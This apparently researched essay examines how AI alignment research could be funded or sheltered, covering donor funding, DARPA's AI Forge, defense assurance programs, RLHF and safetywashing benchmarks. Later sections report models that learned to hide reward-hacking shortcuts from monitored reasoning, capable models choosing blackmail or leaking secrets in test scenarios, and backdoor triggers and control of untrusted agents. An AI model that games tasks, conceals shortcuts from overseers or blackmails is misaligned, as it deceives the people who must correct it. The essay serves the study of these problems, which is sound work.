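A company can reduce this conflict by letting someone else choose the research. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI said it did so partly because the fund already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI therefore did not have to pick the projects itself, although it can still decide whether to give again.

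Freedom to publish is also incomplete. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on something Anthropic had removed. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, although METR had much more freedom than oceanographers who had seen the Navy's secret maps.

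Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Safety researchers may sometimes agree with a host that wants secrecy, because publishing a way to speed up AI research might bring dangerous systems sooner. Climate scientists never faced this risk, since publishing carbon dioxide measurements did not put more carbon dioxide in the air. Much other safety work is easier to release, and participants in Anthropic's program for outside researchers usually publish their results.

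### Funders the climate scientists lacked

AI safety also differs from early climate research in having its own funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The figures below come mostly from the funders' statements. They can't be added up, because several include money for other causes and some funders pass money to each other.

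| Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion | All causes, 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion | All causes, planned for 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million | AI risk, first half of 2026 |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | All causes, planned for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30–40 million a year | Mostly AI risk, recent years |

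Individual AI safety research groups can now raise more than the whole field of climate change research once received. In the mid-1960s, the US government spent only about $10 million to $25 million a year on climate change research, in today's money. The nonprofit FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, although it may spend the money over several years (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Redwood Research has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

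Donor funding for AI safety may grow a lot. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that donors could soon have $37 billion to $100 billion a year to spend on all causes. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $370 million to $1 billion a year.

With this much money available, few researchers need shelter now. But a lot of the money depends on the success of AI companies. Stan reported in September that the next wave of donations was waiting for two companies to list their shares. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has since done so. In October Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan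 Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have a lot of their wealth in AI.

Another person Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress slowed. That is partly right, since researchers would have less need to hurry. But they would also have more time to finish difficult projects, if someone still paid them.

A patron can also change its mind without losing any money. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in what safety researchers find. OpenAI says the foundation will support independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. But the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes technical alignment as "only one part of the puzzle", alongside problems such as biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. These are reasonable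 to fund, but they will compete with alignment research for the same budget.

The best second funder would have an income that does not depend on AI shares. Governments come closest, and the UK institute already has a system for choosing projects. But governments lose interest too, and a crash that hurt the whole economy would reduce their tax revenue.

### How much time is left?

Sheltered climate research took more than a decade to produce its main results. Revelle went to Bikini in 1946 and published with Suess in 1957. The Weather Bureau created Smagorinsky's section in 1955, and Manabe and Wetherald published their calculation in 1967. If AI safety research also took 11 or 12 years, a sheltered program that started now would produce its main results in about 2038.

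Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that this would be too late. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the tests, and an estimate of 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. If AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI, the process could reinforce itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, would lead to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

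Forecasts of rapid progress deserve more weight than they did a few years ago. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little progress.

Other researchers expect a longer wait. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says people should treat AI as a "normal technology" unless something like self-improving AI causes a sudden break. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. That would leave a sheltered program about 14 years, just long enough judging by the climate cases.

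Erdil was debating Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. They also disagreed about whether AI will surpass the best human experts in every field before 2029, which Erdil thinks is about 20% likely and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Shelter is of little use if that happens, so its value depends on the chance that it doesn't, which is about 80% for Erdil and less than 50% for Kokotajlo. If Kokotajlo's estimate were 60%, leaving a 40% chance of a slower future, planning for one would be twice as valuable on Erdil's view as on his, but even Kokotajlo would have some reason to do it.

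But AI progress could be slower without stalling. If AI improved steadily until 2040 and the public stayed worried the whole time, researchers could keep asking for money openly. AI might also speed up alignment research, so that a sheltered program would need fewer than 12 years.

### Lessons from fields that donors built

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines several young fields, chosen partly because they resembled research on AI risk in 2016. Muehlhauser, who wrote it for the organization that became Coefficient Giving, concluded that the obvious ways to grow a field, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centers, often work.

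Muehlhauser's most detailed case is bioethics. Foundations and other early funders spent roughly $10 million to $20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a medical ethics course, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser thinks the funders were lucky as well as sensible, because American doctors had neglected the subject and left room for outsiders. He quotes Robert Baker, a historian of medical ethics, who points out that European doctors faced the same new technologies but kept control of medical ethics, and that bioethicists there had much less influence.

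This case favors asking for money openly. Muehlhauser's account of the U.S. conservative legal movement is also a reason to be wary of commercial hosts. The movement's early law firms relied on local businessmen, who dropped their free-market principles whenever government action would help their own companies. Michael Horowitz advised the movement in a 1980 report to depend less on business and invest in long-term intellectual work at universities. Several foundations followed this advice, and the movement became much more successful.

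The failures Muehlhauser describes are more relevant to researchers who do need a host. Advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology (machines that would build things atom by atom) sought publicity before they had done much science. They also disparaged established scientists in neighboring fields, who might otherwise have helped them. Cryobiologists changed their society's rules to keep cryonics supporters out. When the US government set up a national nanotechnology program in 2003, it largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field, and favored more practical chemistry and materials science. A host for AI safety research could likewise adopt the word "safety" and spend the money on something else.

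Muehlhauser acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. He skimmed many of his sources, and he says that cryonics and nanotechnology may have grown slowly simply because their main claims were doubtful. He also found that fields differed widely in who paid for them and why they grew, which is a good reason not to copy any one of them. He mostly studied fields that people were deliberately trying to build, so his cases can show whether direct funding works but provide little evidence about shelter.

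## Can defense programs on AI assurance host alignment research?

Defense programs can host some alignment research, and in 2026 one began recruiting researchers for it. AI Forge is a joint program of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that once paid for climate modeling under the name Nile Blue. It offers universities money to work on explaining AI systems, controlling them and defending them against attack. But the program is small, each project lasts only a year, and the Pentagon wants the results so that it can use more AI, which some alignment researchers would rather not help with.

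### One line in the AI Action Plan

Armed forces need AI assurance, the testing and evidence meant to justify trusting an AI system in a given use. A company can release a chatbot that is right most of the time and fix its mistakes later, but an officer who uses software to tell a missile from an airliner can't depend on later fixes.

In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which set out policies for keeping the country ahead in AI. In one line, the plan called for DARPA to lead a program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". An adversarially robust system keeps working properly while someone tries to fool or corrupt it. DARPA was to work with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that has since added "Super Intelligence" to its name.

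In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 research problems, which DARPA published in June. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the resulting guide for applicants, sorts them into three areas:

- Interpretability covers finding out why a system acted as it did, including when it fails only after a long series of actions. It also covers checking scientific results that human experts can no longer judge alone.
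- Control covers getting systems to recognize when they are unsure and ask for help, limiting what an untrusted system can do, and correcting it while it runs.
- Adversarial robustness covers tampered training data, attackers who learn from each attempt, and groups of AI systems in which an enemy has taken over some members.

Matthew Marge, who runs the program, argues that nobody else will solve these problems. In an August talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026) said that commercial AI aims for speed and usefulness, that national security needs "verifiable trust under fire", and that the market would not close the gap. Universities have the researchers but not the computing power, and the companies that have it concentrate on a narrower range of problems.

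DARPA promised to revise the list every six months. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, from GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, outlines the second version. It has nine problems in four areas, and assurance is now an area of its own. One of the nine is how to control AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves.

### A small program in a huge department

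DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June, mentions several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more each. The limit in the first round was $1.5 million, including overhead, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Recipients also get computing time and access to the companies' models.

DARPA's announcement and guide give no total budget. If "several" means five to ten projects a year at $1.5 million each, the awards would total $7.5 million to $15 million a year. The higher figure is less than half of Redwood Research's grant from Coefficient Giving. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts the Pentagon's total request for that year at $1.45 trillion, so even at $15 million, AI Forge would get about one dollar in every 100,000.

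A small share of a large budget can still be enough. In the mid-1960s, when Manabe was building his models, the government's spending on climate change research was, in today's money, not much more than AI Forge's awards would cost. But the Weather Bureau's ordinary budget covered most of Manabe's programmers and computer time, while a university team in AI Forge has to list its costs in advance and demonstrate results after 12 months.

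Competition for the awards will probably be stiff. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request, and 129 institutions had joined the program by late August. Each institution may submit one five-page proposal per round, on one problem. If all 129 applied and five to ten won, the success rate would be 4% to 8%.

Applications for the first round had closed by the end of August, but the program's website still listed no active projects or published results. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026. So the evidence about AI Forge is limited to what DARPA has asked for, and it is too early to know what researchers will produce.

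### Problems in common

Much of the guide could have come from an alignment research group. DARPA attributes many AI failures to two kinds of mistake about goals, and alignment researchers use the same names for them.

Goal misspecification means the training rewards something other than what people wanted. Suppose a team trains a cyber-defense system to reduce the number of alerts. The training would reward the system for stopping more attacks, but also for switching off the sensors that raise the alerts. Goal misgeneralization means a system learns a goal that fits its training but not the situations it meets later. A patrol robot that has only guarded fenced sites may have learned to follow fences, and nobody will notice until it reaches a site without one.

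DARPA also wants its research to lay the groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". That is close to the central aim of alignment research. No Navy contract of the 1950s came nearly as close to mentioning global warming.

Redwood Research, which did much to establish AI control as a subject, uses "control" to mean precautions that should work even if a system is deliberately trying to get around them. DARPA defines the word more broadly, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is nearly a definition of alignment. DARPA's usage also includes Redwood's meaning, because one of the June problems is how to contain an agent whose goals may differ from its operator's.

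| Problem that alignment researchers study | Does AI Forge ask for work on it? |
|---|---|
| Training rewards the wrong thing | Yes |
| A system behaves differently when it can tell that it is in a test | Yes |
| People have to judge work that they could not do themselves | Yes, mainly for scientific results |
| A system may be working against its operators | Yes |
| AI systems do research, including on AI | Yes, more directly in the second list |
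| A system goes on learning after people have tested it | Mostly as a way in for attackers |
| The people giving the orders want something harmful | No |
| Nobody can show that a system is safe enough to build | No |

### Questions AI Forge does not ask

Test results may no longer apply to a system that keeps learning after it is tested. DARPA already "takes the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and it asks researchers to make the learning secure. An alignment researcher might instead conclude that nobody should use such a system in a war until someone has solved this problem.

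The program also takes the operator's intentions as given. This is reasonable when the danger is a machine that misunderstands its orders. But soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and an army of machines that carried out every order would remove that check on its commanders. DARPA could fairly answer that courts and Congress exist to restrain commanders, and that weapons that sometimes ignored their instructions would make nobody safer. Even so, researchers who worry about AI helping a small group seize power have no reason to apply to the program.

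AI Forge also doesn't cover whether some systems are too dangerous to build, or how rival countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement to stop. DARPA describes the program's purpose as making "American AI dominance" secure and reliable. Research on AI control done for that purpose can still be useful to everyone, as the Princeton forecasters' work was when the Navy funded it. But policy research on slowing AI development would need another funder, just as the social and economic study of warming did in 1981.

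The one-year limit rules out some work even on the problems DARPA has listed. A team can show within 12 months that a method keeps a current system under control. It is harder to establish whether the method would still work on a system that can work out what the method is doing, and this may take years of theory with nothing to demonstrate along the way. Revelle worked on seawater chemistry on and off for ten years before he found the buffer effect.

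One advantage of a short project is that it produces results sooner. If AI research is about to speed up as much as some forecasters expect, results in 2027 will be far more useful than results in 2038.

### Assurance research before AI Forge

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies funded related work before most people had heard of large language models. Three earlier programs produced tools and partial solutions.

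DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in 2017 to find ways of trusting vehicles and aircraft that use machine learning. In one project, a neural network used a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway, while simpler software monitored the aircraft for signs of trouble and could stop it. The engineers did not need to understand the network completely because they could check the simpler software. This approach works when someone can define trouble in advance, such as leaving the runway. Defining it is much harder for a system that writes code or gives advice.

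The next program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), began soon afterwards. It dealt with attacks such as a printed pattern that makes a camera system mistake one object for another. Its researchers released tools that anyone can use to test a defense, but nobody found a general way to guarantee robustness against these attacks.

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran a program called TrojAI to look for hidden behavior in AI models. An enemy who tampers with a model's training can make it behave normally until a secret trigger appears in its input. The program gave research teams collections of models, some tampered with, and asked them to identify the tampered ones. The teams often could, but a method that worked on one kind of model did not always work on another.

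TrojAI is probably the closest parallel to Revelle's waste-disposal work. The intelligence agencies were worried about sabotage, while alignment researchers worry that a model nobody has tampered with may behave well when people are watching and differently when they aren't. Both need a way to find behavior that ordinary tests miss. The overlap is partial because the TrojAI organizers planted the triggers themselves and knew the right answers. If a model develops a hidden goal by accident, it may have no single trigger, and researchers have no known answers to check their results against.

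A fourth program, CLARA, runs alongside AI Forge. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes the program's aim as combining machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software follows explicit logical rules that people can check. Each project can receive up to $2 million over two years. Proposals were due in April 2026, so it will be some time before there are results.

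### Would the Pentagon keep paying?

If AI progress stalled and donors lost interest, the Pentagon would still own many AI systems it did not fully trust. DARPA researchers say the military's need for high assurance is already slowing its adoption of AI, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. That need is the best reason to expect that defense programs could shelter alignment research. The climate research that survived in the early 1980s was mostly work its host institutions needed, and the armed forces need to know what their software will do even if nobody is worried about superintelligence.

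The Pentagon's need for AI assurance would protect some kinds of research more than others. If AI progress stalled, the Pentagon would have systems much like those of 2026, so it would fund work to understand them. It would have less reason to fund work on controlling systems far more capable than people, which by then might seem like science fiction again. Researchers would have to fit that work into other projects, as Plass did with carbon dioxide, but AI Forge's awards leave little spare time or money for it.

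DARPA is also a poor source of long-term funding. It funds research for fixed terms, as the Nile Blue modelers found, and its program managers usually leave after a few years. The NSF helps run AI Forge and could continue its best projects, but the NSF's own troubles since 2025 make that less certain than it once was.

### Drift toward the mission

A host can keep a program's name while changing what it pays for. AI Forge's second list of research problems drops the separate headings on tampered training data and on tracing where the parts of an AI system came from, although other headings may cover some of the same ground. Three of the four areas now include a question about military missions, such as whether operators can keep authority over AI agents "as mission objectives change". A student who chose a thesis topic from the June list could find by autumn that the program no longer sought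 work on it.

Not all of the changes move the program away from alignment, however. The new problem on AI systems that do research by themselves matters more to alignment researchers than most of the first list. Defenders of the program can also argue that frequent revision is the only sensible policy in a field that moves this fast, since a five-year plan written in 2021 would have contained little about AI agents.

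The companies are another source of drift. They helped choose the problems, sit on an advisory board, and supply the models and much of the computing. DARPA tells them that AI Forge can help them "expand national security credibility" and shape how people will check the next generation of AI systems. A company has reason to prefer checks that its products can pass. But researchers can hardly study the most capable models without the companies, and a governing council led by DARPA and the NSF makes the final choice of projects.

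Some researchers believe the program's success could cause harm. DARPA hypothesizes that the research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. In the joint NSF-DARPA announcement, NSF official Erwin Gianchandani said the program would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". A method that makes AI agents slightly more trustworthy could lead armies to let them make decisions that people would otherwise have made.

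Supporters answer that armed forces will use AI whatever alignment researchers do, and that a failure in a weapon or an intelligence system could be among the worst AI failures. They want alignment methods used in those systems, not only in chatbots. Their argument is strong if militaries will adopt AI anyway, but weaker if poor assurance is holding adoption back, as DARPA's own researchers believe.

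### Open research, for now

AI Forge's publication rules are less restrictive than the Navy's were for its seafloor maps. The projects count as fundamental research, the US government's term for work whose results people ordinarily publish. DARPA wants teams to release their software under licenses that let anyone use it.

The June request also asked each university whether it could handle classified research, and whether publication restrictions tended to delay its contracts. These questions may be routine, but they suggest that DARPA has thought about later work that would not be open. The military might want to keep its rivals from learning a successful method for controlling AI systems.

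Events elsewhere show how quickly the government's attitude can change. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA reportedly wanted a small team to do any further research with its own staff. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause, but they withheld their methods and said they had restricted access to the findings.

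Cryptography is unusual because describing a weakness also gives an attacker most of the instructions for exploiting it. Much alignment research doesn't carry this risk, but some does, because a method that finds the part of a model responsible for refusing dangerous requests could also help someone remove that part.

The request also weakens the idea that researchers can avoid secrecy by avoiding defense money. The NSA asked about research the companies had done on their own models. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were attacking its strategy as "ad-hoc". If AI becomes important enough to national security, officials will want to control some results no matter who paid for them. But a grant does make it harder to refuse, because a university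 that depends on the Pentagon for its next award has more to lose than a company with its own income.

### When the patron and the company fall out

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed another risk. Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a term for suppliers that might expose the armed forces to sabotage, and Anthropic went to court.

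The quarrel did not involve AI Forge, but the program depends on companies lending their models to researchers. If the Pentagon stops dealing with one of these companies, a university team halfway through a 12-month project could lose access to the model it is studying. The team could switch to another company's model, though work on one model's internal workings does not always carry over to another. DARPA has not publicly named the eight companies that came to the workshop.

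The dispute may also affect the companies' safety staff. An AI company that wants defense contracts has a reason to avoid publishing research that makes its models look unfit for military use. Supporters of defense work can respond that Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite heavy pressure, and that a supplier with no military customers would have had no influence on the question. That influence matters less if the Pentagon can easily replace the supplier.

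### Who would take the money?

Some of the people best qualified for AI Forge cannot lead a project. Only US universities and military academies may apply, so nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI can take part only as approved partners of a university. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must file a justification and get approval before the team presents its proposal.

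DARPA also checks people on its fundamental research awards for ties to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In April, Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the Pentagon would use AI for some of this screening because a watchdog had found too few staff. Experts warned that the software could misunderstand research partnerships and miss real spying unless people made the final decision. Such misunderstandings could presumably also cast suspicion on an innocent professor. American AI laboratories rely heavily on students from abroad, many of them Chinese, so a professor might reasonably choose a smaller grant with less paperwork.

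Others object to military work on principle. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's software to help the Pentagon analyze drone video, and Google did not renew the contract. Alignment researchers who fear an AI arms race have a further reason to stay away, because they would be helping one of the competitors.

Defenders of military funding have a good reply to part of this objection. Revelle, Suess and Keeling took military help, and their work on carbon dioxide did not become a weapon. A researcher who publishes everything under an open license gives the Pentagon little that its rivals do not also get. But that reply works only while the research stays open, and it does not address objections to armies handing more decisions to machines.

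The participation of 129 institutions is weak evidence that few academics share these worries, because DARPA accepted responses only from university leaders, such as a provost or a vice president for research, and refused them from individual professors. Administrators rarely turn down the chance of a federal contract. The applications for the second and third rounds will show whether established alignment researchers want to do the work.

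## Does alignment research survive being presented as reliability or product work?

Alignment research can survive under another name if the problem it studies also bothers the funder or its customers. Training from human feedback began as alignment research and became standard in commercial chatbots because it made them better products. Funders have less reason to pay for work on faults that no customer would notice, and developers can make such faults harder to see while appearing to fix them.

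### Three descriptions of one project

Suppose a team wants to train an AI model to report when it has taken a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes its tests without doing the job. An army or a hospital might pay for this as reliability, because it needs warning when a system has failed. AI Forge mostly buys reliability. An AI company might pay for it as product quality, because customers dislike finding out later that their software doesn't work. The company might also pay for it as capability, because developers can give longer and harder tasks to a model that reports its own failures.

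| Description | What the funder gets | What the funder has little reason to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Fewer failures in a known use, and evidence of this | Research on failures that only far more capable systems would have |
| Product quality | Answers that customers prefer | Research on faults that customers can't see |
| Capability | Systems that can do harder work | Research that might show a system is too dangerous to build |

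Capability is the riskiest of these descriptions, because the funder counts the research as a success if it makes AI more powerful.

### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its answers:

1. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
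3. Developers train the first model to produce answers that score highly.

The usual formula for turning scores into predictions is:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 50% if their scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher. The scores measure only what people prefer, so a model can raise them by giving answers that are better or that merely look better.

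In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he first wrote about this approach in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. He initially considered a demonstration with automatic feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him that human feedback would be more persuasive. A larger team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and some of Christiano's colleagues then began adapting the method for products. He left in early 2021 to work on theory.

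Christiano wanted RLHF to be a foundation for harder research, such as using AI assistants to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no interest in its deeper problems. He argues it is hard to interest people in how RLHF might fail before anyone has built it. This is probably the best argument for starting with alignment research that is useful to companies.

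### Did it speed up AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Critics said that alignment researchers had helped start a commercial race. One critic, commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI research, and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success.

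The same critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought the $10 billion would speed up AI three to five times as much as ordinary investment, which would raise Christiano's estimate to three to ten weeks. Christiano also guessed that holding back ChatGPT altogether would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks.

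Christiano and the critic also disagreed about how much RLHF had added. The main alternative was to train a model to imitate good sample conversations. Christiano thought this would have worked almost as well, and that ChatGPT amazed people mainly because it was easy to use and they had not noticed earlier progress. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that it seemed commercially useless. But this example supports the critic only if Microsoft had not used RLHF, which was a guess.

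Another commenter argued that the work could not have done any good, because either companies would have developed RLHF anyway and the alignment researchers had made no difference, or they wouldn't have and the researchers had sped up AI. Christiano replied that it matters when and how people develop a method, and that any harm from speeding up AI has to be weighed against the benefits. He estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days, though he was judging his own work and everyone's numbers were guesses.

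RLHF survived as product work, but its original purpose may not have. Companies needed chatbots that people liked, and RLHF provided them before anyone knew how to judge work that people can't evaluate. Christiano himself warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

### When a better model looks like a safer one

If a safety score rises whenever a company builds a more capable model, the company can claim progress on safety without doing any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for this practice and tests how many common safety benchmarks allow it.

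They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, for each safety benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. They arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

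| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite tricks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
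| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability correlated with each other at 67.5% on average, so by this measure the first four safety benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied had this problem.

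Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how a safety measure can go wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. The Brier score, a common measure of error where lower is better, gives the first model 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The second model scores about five times better because it knows more, even though the two are equally well calibrated. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

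These results suggest that research on flattery is more likely to need separate funding than research on models' knowledge of ethics. A company that builds more capable models will probably improve that knowledge without help from alignment researchers. Flattery got worse as models became more capable, and a product team may be slow to remove it because many customers enjoy it.

Ren and colleagues also tested models before safety training and found similar patterns, with correlations with capability of 69.7% for TruthfulQA and −65.6% for sycophancy. This suggests that the patterns don't arise only because the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training.

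For alignment researchers, the study's more serious limit is that it left out interpretability and tampering detection because those fields had no well-established benchmarks. It therefore can't support its sweeping conclusion that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research. A high correlation also doesn't make a problem unimportant, though it suggests that more capable models will have less of it.

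Later research partly supports the study. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one, the model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which records are unsafe. The main score had a 76% correlation with general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 16%, so the choice of score matters. Small samples can also be very misleading, since the second correlation was 85% when the team had tested just nine models. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models tested on the main score.

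Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −44% between capability and avoiding such behavior. This fits the negative results in *Safetywashing*. But in another comparison, of 18 models, a correlation ranged from −22% to 39% depending on which company's models were left out. The middling correlations in *Safetywashing*, which come from 26 models, are therefore less certain than those around 80%.

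*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked models in similar orders, but safety benchmarks labeled "refusal" or "bias" often ranked them differently. A funder who pays for a better "safety score" could therefore get quite different things depending on the test. More encouragingly, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have. Safety research can therefore add something that ordinary product development does not.

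### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad behavior. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. The model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

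Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts rose by the same percentage, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the 100 were silent, compared with about 46 of the 126, so silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. But the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, and Google had to infer many of the shortcuts from features of the solutions.

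A product team that counted only complaints about visible cheating might have called this run a success. Alignment researchers would much prefer a model that cheats openly, because people can catch it. Both groups could describe their goal as "fewer shortcuts", so a project with that title could easily end up training models to hide their shortcuts.

Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the system that scored the model could see the model's written reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood guessed that a few hours of checking would have revealed the problem and that one person could have largely prevented it with a couple of weeks' work.

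Redwood explained that Anthropic had not prioritized protecting the reasoning because its safety case did not depend much on it. Redwood also doubted that these accidents were the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. OpenAI seems to have avoided the mistake because some of its staff worked hard to prevent it. So a commercial company can protect this kind of safety work, but probably only if it makes someone responsible for it, since customers are unlikely to complain if it is neglected.

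### New names for government institutes

Governments have also changed how they describe this work. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute continued its alignment research under the new name. It later set up the Alignment Project, which OpenAI has promised to support. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* credits the institute with a 2026 study of whether models that learn to cheat in training go on to misbehave in other ways. The researchers repeated an Anthropic experiment using models that anyone can download. The models consistently learned to cheat on programming problems, but other bad behavior appeared only in some tests and some runs.

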